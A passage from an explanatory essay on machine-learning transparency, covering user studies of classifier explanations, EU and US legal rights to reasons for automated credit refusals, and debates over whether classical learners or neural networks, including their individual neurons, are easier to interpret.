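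The eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight because that number overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, like the SVM's negative weight for "Hotmail". Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people may also have mistaken the negative weight for rooms for an error.

A long list of features can also make a model seem harder to understand. In a survey for *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021), people rated a linear model with 14 features as harder to understand than a model with six visible contributions and a black box that supplied 10% of the prediction. The differences were small, and the ratings don't measure how well people understood the models.

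### Correcting a naive Bayes classifier

The apartment hunters could look at the weights but not change them. In two studies of text classifiers, researchers also asked people to correct the program's reasoning.

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, gave printed e-mails from one Enron employee to 13 students with no computer science background. A program had sorted the e-mails into four folders, and each e-mail came with one of three kinds of explanation. The first was a rule. The second, based on naive Bayes, listed up to five words that counted most for the chosen folder and up to five that counted most against it. The third, also based on naive Bayes, showed a similar message from the training mail. The students could write whatever they liked on the printouts.

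Nine of the 13 participants found the rules easiest to understand. Nearly all of them correctly predicted where the program would put a new e-mail after working with rules or keywords, but only four did after working with similar messages. This suggests that showing an SVM's support vectors may not explain it well, since readers would also have to judge how similar two examples are.

The words that counted against the chosen folder confused people. "I guess I really don't understand what it's doing here," one student said. Stumpf and colleagues considered leaving such words out of the explanation. This would make the list easier to read but could misrepresent a close decision. For example, a reader who saw only the seven spam words in Graham's atypical message would think it was obviously spam.

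The students made 331 criticisms and suggestions. Just over half were about which words the program should use, and another 12% were about the weights. About four in five of the 331 drew on knowledge of English, common sense or knowledge of Enron. When the students disagreed with the program about a folder, they were right nearly 80% of the time, judging by where the employee had filed the message.

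This knowledge was harder to use. Stumpf and colleagues turned the suggestions about words and weights into constraints on naive Bayes, retrained it and tested it on 371 other messages. Accuracy fell by about 5% when they used the suggestions students had made in response to keywords. Students often proposed words the program had already learned, such as "enron" for the folder of Enron news, and some constraints forced other parameters to worse values.

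A second method worked better. It treated each student's chosen words as a separate simple classifier, which helped naive Bayes label more messages for its own training. With the same suggestions, this method improved accuracy for 11 of the 13 students. In a related experiment, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues let people give keyword feedback while the classifier was running. Accuracy improved, but the classifier's behaviour often fluctuated widely at first.

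Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built a program that lets users change a classifier by editing its explanation. The classifier uses naive Bayes to sort messages into "hockey" and "baseball". Each word has two bars, which show how probable it is in each class. Users can drag the bars up or down, add words and delete them. Raising a bar increases the count that smoothing adds for that word and class. The program starts with ten words, because using fifty had not improved accuracy in the researchers' tests.

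Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve a classifier trained on ten messages. Forty used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. Everyone then took a test in which they had to say why a new classifier would assign each of 12 short messages to a topic. Some answers depended on an obvious word, some on a word with no clear link to the topic, and some on the prior, which favored the class with more training messages.

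| What decided the classification | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious word (out of 8) | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| A less obvious word (out of 8) | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| The sizes of the classes (out of 8) | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Total (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

Nearly all of the reliable difference came from the less obvious words. But only the first group had a chart of the new classifier's important words during the test. The result therefore shows that people can read such a chart and apply it to new messages, but not that they gained a better understanding of naive Bayes. Hardly anyone understood the prior, even though the program had shown it as a bar chart with every prediction.

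People who could adjust the words also built better classifiers, with an average F-measure of .85, compared with .77 for those who couldn't. They deleted about seven of the ten starting words and added more than thirty. Most people know some words associated with hockey or baseball, so they could supply evidence missing from the ten training messages. People with higher test scores tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was only .28.

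The short word list had a drawback. Kulesza and colleagues later retrained each person's classifier using all the words in the messages that person had labelled. The group without explanations then scored .94, compared with .87 for the group with explanations. The group without explanations had labelled more messages, 182 on average compared with 47, and its advantage disappeared when Kulesza and colleagues compared the groups after equal numbers of actions. Still, someone with plenty of time to label mail may get a better filter by using a model too large to read.

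### Seeing a model or adjusting its predictions

The people who saw Kulesza and colleagues' explanations could also act on them, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of seeing explanations from the benefit of acting on them. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues varied the two independently in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025). Their 280 participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, using six features such as temperature and time of day. The model adds up one contribution per feature, as a linear model does, but each contribution can follow a curve. Some participants saw these curves before they started. Some could only use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, some could adjust them by up to 50 bikes, and others could adjust them as much as they liked.

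The people in the first two of these groups chose whether to use the model before making any predictions. Of those who could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes, 74% chose to use it, compared with 51% of those who couldn't adjust them. Seeing the curves made little difference to this choice. Of the people who saw them, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't. The average error was 109 bikes for people who saw the curves and 116 for those who didn't, but the difference was not significant. The model's own average error was about 80.

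Transparency could still have a small benefit. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect of the size they observed. They also showed the curves only once and didn't check whether participants had studied them. Their participants could correct only predictions, whereas Kulesza and colleagues' participants could correct the model itself, which required knowing what was in it.

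### Hotel reviews

People are very bad at recognising fake hotel reviews. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) tested whether a linear SVM could help them. The SVM used a bag of words and classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. Lai and Tan gave each kind of help to a separate group of 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each. One kind, "highlighted words", shaded the ten words in a review with the largest weights, using darker shades for larger weights, but didn't show whether each word suggested a genuine or a fake review.

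| Help | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| The SVM's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar training reviews | 69.7% |
| The verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the SVM is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlighted words improved people's accuracy only slightly when shown without the SVM's prediction. Adding them to the prediction raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points, but nearly all of that gain could have come from people trusting the SVM more, without understanding it any better. People who saw both agreed with the prediction 78.7% of the time. If they had agreed equally often with correct and incorrect predictions, their accuracy would have been about 71%. Their actual accuracy implies that they accepted about 79% of the correct predictions and 74% of the incorrect ones.

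Lai and Tan also highlighted words at random, and this too made people more likely to follow the verdict, though less than the real highlights did. Falsely telling people that the SVM was only 50% accurate also made them more likely to follow it, but this effect largely disappeared when the researchers added that the SVM would be right 5 times out of 10.

Other experiments have the same weakness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) discusses three studies that deliberately gave people incorrect explanations. All three measured people's accuracy with the program's help, so any change could have come from trust or reliance. Findings also differ on which kind of explanation is best. According to *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), one stock-trading experiment found that people over-relied on a confident but wrong program more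 often when shown examples than when shown rules or lists of features.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) used the same hotel reviews to test how well people understood a model. Participants guessed whether a linear bag-of-words model would classify each review as genuine or fake. They then had three minutes to change the model's classification by editing the review, without changing its description of the hotel. They could see the model's confidence change as they typed. For 20 of the 30 reviews, one group also saw the model's weights as highlights after guessing. Nobody saw the weights for the other ten, which tested what people had learned.

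| Result | With weights in training | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses of the model's verdict | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Verdicts reversed while the weights were visible | 36.7% | 8.2% |
| Verdicts reversed in the later test | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| Average fall in confidence in the later test | 8.9 points | 5.9 points |

Seeing the weights hardly helped people predict the model's classification, even though the model was linear and they had spent up to 90 minutes with it. A review contains far too many words for anyone to add up their weights mentally, and few people have useful intuitions about which words suggest that a review is fake. The weights helped a great deal when people edited a review to change its classification, because they could start with a single highlighted word. Most of that advantage disappeared when the highlights were removed.

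A short list of words had a more lasting effect. Arora and colleagues also asked people to reverse the verdicts of BERT, a neural network that processes language. They trained a linear model to imitate BERT, then showed people highlights and the linear model's 20 strongest words for each class. In the later test, these people reversed 31.6% of the verdicts, compared with 12.4% for people who had seen no explanation. Highlights from LIME didn't help. People can apparently remember something from forty words that apply to every review, but not from highlights that change with each one.

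The reviews also show how much people's understanding depends on what they already know. In LIME's newsgroup experiments, lay workers could see that "Posting" had nothing to do with religion, but someone who sees "my" highlighted in a hotel review has no such background knowledge. One of Lai and Tan's participants did theorize that fake reviews use "my" and "I" more often, but got the idea from the training examples.

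### Lay participants and expert auditors

Nearly all these participants were laypeople who spent at most an hour or two with a model that didn't affect them. An auditor may have statistical training, access to the data and weeks to work. Peters needed only a list of the most-used tokens to find that his filter had learned Bruce Guenter's address. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the apartment with three bathrooms by looking at their model's coefficients, which made it obvious that extra bathrooms would inflate the price. They acknowledge that this would have been harder with a black box. The coefficients therefore helped the researchers find the fault, although they didn't alert the participants to it.

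This is a good reason not to conclude from the apartment experiments that visible parameters are useless. But the researchers also had a different task from their participants. They were looking for an apartment on which the model would fail, while the participants were trying to price a given one. Arora and colleagues' editing task is closer to an audit, and much like Burrell's deletion of words from the "419" letter. In Arora and colleagues' task, laypeople who could see the weights succeeded more than four times as often as people who couldn't. This suggests that people's purpose in looking at parameters matters at least as much as their expertise.

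The results from laypeople are still relevant to experts. A loan officer who handles forty applications a day is in much the same position as the people pricing apartments, and may have just as little time to notice an odd case. Lai and Tan cite earlier research in which even doctors struggled to interpret numbers and act on them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say, however, that their results might not hold for some users, including domain experts and data scientists. They suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them.

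*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared white-box with black-box assistance in a clinical task, finding brief arousals in sleep recordings. With white-box assistance, people's F-measure for finding individual arousals was 18% higher on average, and about 30% higher when they used the assistance for quality control. Participants also rated white-box assistance as more useful and easier to check. However, its advantage for the total number of arousals was not statistically significant.

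## What must a person be told when a model rejects them: the formula or the reasons?

The participants in these experiments were using a model, but models also make decisions about people who never see the model. Those people usually get a short reason, if they get anything. For example, *Learn why a message ended up in your spam folder* (Czajka, 2012) announced that Google would put a brief explanation at the top of every message in Gmail's spam folder, partly to teach users about scams. The feature still exists, and Google's current help page, *Report spam in Gmail*, lists reasons such as a sender's address that imitates a familiar one, an empty message and a policy set by the user's employer.

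Spam Resource's *Gmail* (2025) collects nine different notices from one month's spam. Some give a fact the recipient can check, such as having unsubscribed from the mailing list, and explain how to get future messages into the inbox. Others are vaguer, such as "This message is similar to messages that were identified as spam in the past," which leaves the similarity unspecified. None of the nine mentions a score, a weight or a threshold. More detail would also show spammers what to change.

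One reader commented that newsletters had landed in the spam folder with a notice that the reader had reported them as spam. The reader denied this and suspected that the real cause was not having opened them for a while. This is only one person's account, but the notice gave that person no way to check the cause. The notices also go to the recipient, although the filter rejected the sender's message.

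### The right to "meaningful information"

A misfiled e-mail rarely does much harm, but someone refused a loan by a model may have a legal right to know more about the decision. In the European Union, the main source of this right is Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to learn what consequences to expect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

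"The logic involved" could mean the formula with all its parameters, or only the reasons for one result. Credit scoring is a good test of the difference because lenders commonly use linear scorecards. Each fact about the applicant earns points, and the lender compares the total with a pass mark. A scorecard is much like a naive Bayes filter with a very small vocabulary, so its formula is simple enough to write down.

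The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued in court that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It lost in 2019. When CK tried to have the ruling enforced, the city of Vienna decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had disclosed nothing new.

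CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which found clear signs that the agency's information was wrong. The score that CK had received showed very good credit, yet the actual assessment had led to her refusal. The court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the agency should disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
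- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

With this list, CK could have recalculated her own score. The expert also wanted her to get a list of the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the information was accurate.

### What the Court required

The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR gave CK a right to all this. The judges began with the word "meaningful". Its Dutch equivalent means "useful", its Romanian equivalent means "relevant", and its Spanish equivalent emphasises importance. The judges decided that all these senses apply together. They then considered the information's purpose. The GDPR gives people the right to contest an automated decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The judges concluded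 that Article 15(1)(h) provides a genuine right to an explanation.

But they held that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even if the calculation is complex, the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets CK understand which of her data it used. For a credit profile like hers, the Viennese court could find it sufficient if the agency told her how much the result would have changed had her personal data been different.

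This last suggestion is a flip condition, one of the kinds of explanation discussed earlier for spam filters. An invented scorecard with a pass mark of 100 shows how it differs from the formula:

| Factor | Applicant's situation | Points | Best situation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | Under 2 years | 10 | 5 years or more | 30 |
| Income | Under $30,000 | 20 | Over $50,000 | 50 |
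| Age of automobile | Over 10 years | 5 | Under 3 years | 20 |
| Payment record | One late payment | 45 | No late payments | 60 |
| Total | | 80 | | 160 |

The applicant needed 20 more points. Five years at the same address would have been enough, and so would an income over $50,000. A newer car or a clean payment record would have added only 15 points each, but the two together would have been enough. An applicant with the full scorecard could work all this out, so here the formula is more informative than any single change that would have reversed the decision.

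The Court's wording may leave room for such cases. It objected to the *mere* communication of a *complex* formula, so a lender could perhaps satisfy the Court with a short scorecard and a few sentences of guidance. The apartment study gives some support to the Court's doubts about formulas, since people who saw eight coefficients were no better at predicting the model's output than people who saw none. However, those participants had less reason to do the arithmetic than someone who has been refused a loan.

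A flip condition can also leave out something important. If the agency had told CK only that she would have passed with a different address, she wouldn't have learned whether her sex or age had lowered her score. The requirement that she understand which data the agency used should prevent this. The press release *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) adds that she must be able to understand how the agency used those data.

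Checking that the explanation is true is harder. The Viennese court had warned that the right would be useless if companies could give false information. The Court of Justice required the agency to explain how the actual assessment had produced its result, including why this differed from the result CK had been sent, but did not order it to give her everything on the expert's list.

It also limited the use of secrecy. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. This could solve part of the verification problem, because a court's expert could recalculate a score from the formula and compare it with the reasons given to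 the applicant, even if the applicant never sees the formula.

SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes an EU consumer credit directive whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. If a credit assessment involves automated processing, applicants can ask for a clear explanation of it and for a person to review it. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those that are solely automated, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the role certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision and of the decision's main elements.

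### Four reasons on an American refusal letter

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal. The lender must also give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low.

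The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on these rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted, so the letter may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

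The CFPB accepts several ways of choosing the reasons and describes two. Both look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. The first uses the average of applicants who only just passed, and the second uses the average of all applicants. With some invented averages, the scorecard above gives these results:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
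|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 22 | 12 | 25 | 15 |
| Income | 20 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| Age of automobile | 5 | 13 | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Payment record | 45 | 42 | −3 | 50 | 5 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects length of residence and age of automobile, while the second selects income and length of residence. Both letters would be accurate, but an applicant who received the first might buy a newer car, reapply and be rejected again with 95 points. The second method ranks factors by the same quantity that SHAP computes for a linear score. The American letter therefore resembles a short list of contributions without the numbers, whereas the European judges suggested telling applicants what change would have reversed the decision.

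These rules remain in place in 2026, though the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on applying them to AI. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on refusal notices, both withdrawn on 12 May 2025. One concerned decisions based on complex algorithms. In the other, the CFPB told lenders using AI not to pick reasons from its sample checklist if those reasons were inaccurate. The withdrawal removed an explanation of the duty, but the commentary still requires lenders to give accurate reasons.

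In April 2026 the agency also amended Regulation B to remove the "effects test", which concerned lending policies that disadvantage a protected group even without any intention to discriminate (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The amendment does not abolish the duty to give reasons. The campaign group Better Markets has complained that a federal bank regulator's AI guidance fails to address the risks to fair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

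### Is inscrutability a choice?

Both legal systems assume that a lender can find out why its model refused someone. Burrell's account of opacity gives a reason to doubt this, since a learned model's calculations may not match any human way of reasoning. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, rejects the idea that this makes some systems impossible to understand. Kroll argues that people who build a system for a purpose must have had some grounds for deciding it was good enough to use, and that others can examine those grounds. Kroll calls it malpractice to use a system without any. Complexity does not excuse them either, because aircraft systems are complex and their makers still provide strong guarantees of safety.

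Kroll would ask for records of the design process, including which alternatives the builders rejected and why, and for tests of how the system behaves in practice. One of Kroll's examples is a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. Good clothes may go with a high income, but they don't make anyone creditworthy, so a careful review should reject the model. An American refusal letter could truthfully give "quality of clothing" as a reason, and the applicant would then know what the lender had scored, but not whether scoring it made sense.

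For the same reason, Kroll doubts that an individual right to explanation is much of a remedy. An explanation may sound plausible even when the result is wrong. Individual explanations also can't reveal unfairness between groups. Kroll cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a tool that rates arrestees' risk of being arrested again. The investigation found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. By Kroll's standard, the 2026 change to Regulation B is a step backwards, because it keeps the individual reasons and drops a test based on results for whole groups.

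The Vienna case supports Kroll's view of where opacity comes from. The expert could list what CK needed in a few lines, and the agency argued that its method was secret, not that it was impossible to understand. Kroll's argument is less convincing for Graham's filter, which surprised even Graham, who had built and tested it. Kroll acknowledges that the mechanisms of learned models are generally hard to understand. A lender can often avoid this difficulty by using a linear scorecard instead of, say, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and to that extent the opacity is a choice. But the scorecard may be less accurate, and its weights can still be hard to explain when its factors overlap.

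The design records and group-level tests Kroll proposes would help a regulator decide whether Dun & Bradstreet should be using its scoring system at all. But they wouldn't have told CK why an agency that had sent her a very good score had also rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

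## Are classical learners more transparent than neural networks?

Classical learners are usually considered more transparent than neural networks. In an essay on the ethics of AI, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses machine learning to decide on mortgage applications. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that its algorithm has no information about race, yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, they write, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. But they call a learner based on decision trees or Bayesian networks "much more transparent to programmer inspection". An auditor might discover that the learner relies on addresses in poor areas.

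A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows between variables that depend on each other. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Naive Bayes is about the simplest example, with one node for the class and an arrow from it to each token, so the remark applies to Graham's filter.

In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, Luke Muehlhauser describes a common view that logic-based programs are generally more transparent than statistical ones and that neural networks are among the least transparent. He also quotes Nusser (2009), who lists support vector machines and neural networks as accurate but hard to interpret, and linear models and decision trees as interpretable but usually less accurate.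 A linear SVM belongs on both lists because it is both a support vector machine and a linear model, which suggests that a method's name is a poor guide to its transparency.

### Muehlhauser's caveats

Muehlhauser had doubts about the common view. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he left open whether this would hold with 100,000 of each. You can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of a statement. In a footnote, he added that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept is not necessarily more transparent than a large neural network.

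Graham's second filter is a partial answer to the question about scale. As a Bayesian network, it has 187,001 nodes. Nobody can survey them all, but each entry is as easy to check as one in a table of ten, because each token's node depends only on the class. In other Bayesian networks, a yes-or-no node with ten such nodes pointing to it needs 1,024 probabilities, and one with twenty needs over a million. So connections between nodes can reduce transparency more than the number of nodes does. The footnote still applies to entries such as "qvp0045".

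Muehlhauser also asked how much of a system's transparency belongs to the system and how much to the interface people use to inspect it. The interface matters a lot in Rspamd. Two mail servers with the same counts classify mail identically, but an administrator can read the table only if they have stored the text of the tokens. Peters found "bruceg" quickly because his program printed the most-used tokens. But an interface can't display what the learner never recorded, such as which words in Graham's table tend to occur together.

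### From a sum to a network

A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, which gives the neuron's activation. A naive Bayes filter does the same when it adds up log-odds contributions and converts the total to a probability, so one can regard it as a network with a single neuron. Larger networks arrange neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input.

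One extra neuron is enough to deprive a word of its fixed weight. Suppose that "free" and "party" are each 1 if the word is present and 0 if not:

hidden neuron = the larger of 0 and (free + party − 1)

score = 2 × free − 3 × hidden neuron

Adding "free" raises the score by 2 in a message without "party" but lowers it by 1 in a message with "party". This network is easy to follow, so a hidden layer alone doesn't make a model incomprehensible. But large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, have billions of weights and dozens of layers, and the behavior of a neuron in a late layer depends on all the layers before it.

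### Lipton and Räz on simple models

Lipton agrees that linear models have more algorithmic transparency than deep (many-layered) networks, but disputes that they have more of the other two kinds. A linear model with enough features is no easier to simulate than a network. And a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match a deep network's accuracy, whereas the network can work on raw or lightly processed data, so a person may understand the network's inputs better. Lipton concludes that choosing between them often means trading algorithmic transparency against decomposability.

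The point about size is clearly right for spam filters. The point about engineered features holds for only some of those features. Rspamd's combinations of nearby words are harder to interpret than single words, and so are the fifty topic shares that Blei and colleagues gave to an SVM. But the features that improved Sahami and colleagues' filter most, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu, were as easy to understand as any word. Lipton's definition of decomposability covers parameters and calculations as well as inputs. A deep network with readable inputs meets only one of these three requirements, and in 2016 there was little reason to think it met the other two.

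In *ML Interpretability: Simple Isn't Easy*, the philosopher Tim Räz examines why some models are commonly called interpretable. He finds that linear models and decision trees are both highly interpretable, but for different reasons. In a linear model, one number gives a feature's effect on every input. A decision tree has no such number, because the same question may appear on several branches with different consequences, but a person can follow any one case down a short path. The tree may be better for explaining to a customer why a bank refused her, while an auditor who wants to know how addresses affect everyone's chances would probably prefer the linear model. Calling simple models transparent therefore conflates several properties, and a neural network could have one of them without the others.

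### Rudin's case for using interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that people should build interpretable models from the start for decisions such as bail and medical treatment, rather than use a second, simpler model to explain a black box. She reasons that the simpler model can't always agree with the black box, or people could use it instead. If its explanation is right for 90% of cases, it is wrong for the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell which group they are in.

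Rudin thinks the trade-off between transparency and accuracy is often a myth when the data consist of meaningful features, and gives an example from criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates arrestees, can use over a hundred pieces of information. A program that searches for short lists of rules found one that was about as accurate on data from Florida. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. People can see objectionable features of these rules, such as their different treatment of men and women, by reading them, without a second model to explain them.

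Transparent models are sometimes less accurate. In Groenen and Greenacre's study of Crohn's disease, a kernel classifier made clearly fewer mistakes than ordinary logistic regression. Rudin would reply that people who can see what a model does can improve the data and retrain it, which may close the gap. Something like this happened with the newsgroup posts about religion, where removing the suspicious words made the SVM more accurate on new web pages.

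Rudin's argument is strong for bail and credit, but it supports short rule lists and scorecards that are deliberately kept small enough to use, rather than classical learners as a group. A Gaussian SVM would fail Rudin's test, and a table of 187,000 word probabilities might fail it too. The argument also barely applies to tasks where no small model performs nearly as well as a large one, such as writing replies to e-mails.

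### Is the subject matter to blame?

For tasks like predicting text, it may be unfair to blame neural networks for being hard to understand. A language model learns from text about nearly everything, so any program that predicted text equally well would presumably need to contain about as much information. That would be far too much for a person to read, whether it was stored as rules, a decision tree or a Bayesian network. Many neural networks can be rewritten as decision trees with identical outputs, but the tree may be astronomically large, and then it wouldn't be transparent either.

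The opposing argument is that two programs with the same knowledge can differ in how well they separate it into parts. A huge hand-written program could have a module for chess, another for grammar and a single table of facts. Nobody could read all of it, but someone who wanted to correct a fact would know where to look, and the correction would take effect wherever the program used that fact. Networks don't come with labelled modules. Designers could build some in, for example by separating the part that predicts events from the part that rates them as good or bad, but nobody knows how much they could separate without making the network less capable.

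With spam filters, we can vary a model's subject and its form separately. Jurafsky and Martin's film-review classifier uses the same kind of formula as Graham's filter. A person can hold the classifier's 20 words in mind but not the filter's 187,000 tokens, and that difference comes entirely from the subject. With Burrell's 1,899-word vocabulary, a linear SVM has a weight for every word, while a Gaussian SVM on the same mail has no word weights. Both sides are therefore partly right, because the subject sets a minimum for how much there is to read and the form determines whether the individual pieces are worth reading.

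### Opaque training

Anders Søgaard (2023), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is opaque in *inference* if we can't tell how it gets from an input to an output, and opaque in *training* if we can't tell how the training data produced its parameters. Most arguments about black boxes concern opacity in inference.

Naive Bayes has its clearest advantage in the second, because anyone can trace an entry to the messages behind it and subtract any of them from the counts. A neural network starts training with random weights. The program works through the examples in small batches, and after each batch it adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment depends on the weights that earlier adjustments produced, so the result depends on the random start and the order of the examples. Finding out exactly what the network would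 have been like without one message generally requires training it again.

Some classical learners lack this advantage. Removing a support vector can change any of a linear SVM's weights, and LDA's results depend on its random initialization, much as a neural network's do. On this criterion, a topic model is closer to a neural network than to a naive Bayes filter, even though its formal description is more like the filter's.

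### Reading single neurons

Until recently, most researchers also believed that a network's individual neurons could not be interpreted. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers called such neurons *polysemantic*. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network to separate the activations into units that were easier to interpret.

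In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata helped find the original examples and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra results are better evidence than the description alone, because a clever person can find something in common between almost any two pictures, but "V shape" also has to fit the new ones.

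Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition made neurons hard to interpret, neurons in smaller versions should have mixed more unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several.

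The evidence is less clear for language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one job or several. Cammarata describes these additional responses as growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

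Some people compared the 90% with a project Cammarata started in 2023, which had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay, points out that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model. When Cammarata went back to that model, he found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a very large increase. The margin of error is only about four percentage points, but it doesn't account for disagreement about what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, says Cammarata defines it too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

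*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, avoids some of that dispute by testing whether descriptions of neurons predict anything. The researchers had AI agents describe neurons in another Qwen model. A second model, given a description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since a vague description such as "something about ships" would often pass. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description. This undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that such a replacement could restore. They still class some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

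In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, studied what each neuron in a language model adds instead of what activates it. An active neuron adds a list of numbers to a running total, which later layers use and which finally determines the next word. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for Saint John. Without that information the two questions seem unrelated, and an automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

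In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions, so this figure doesn't show that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact, so a fact may be readable even when it is spread across many neurons.

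### Would readable neurons make a network like naive Bayes?

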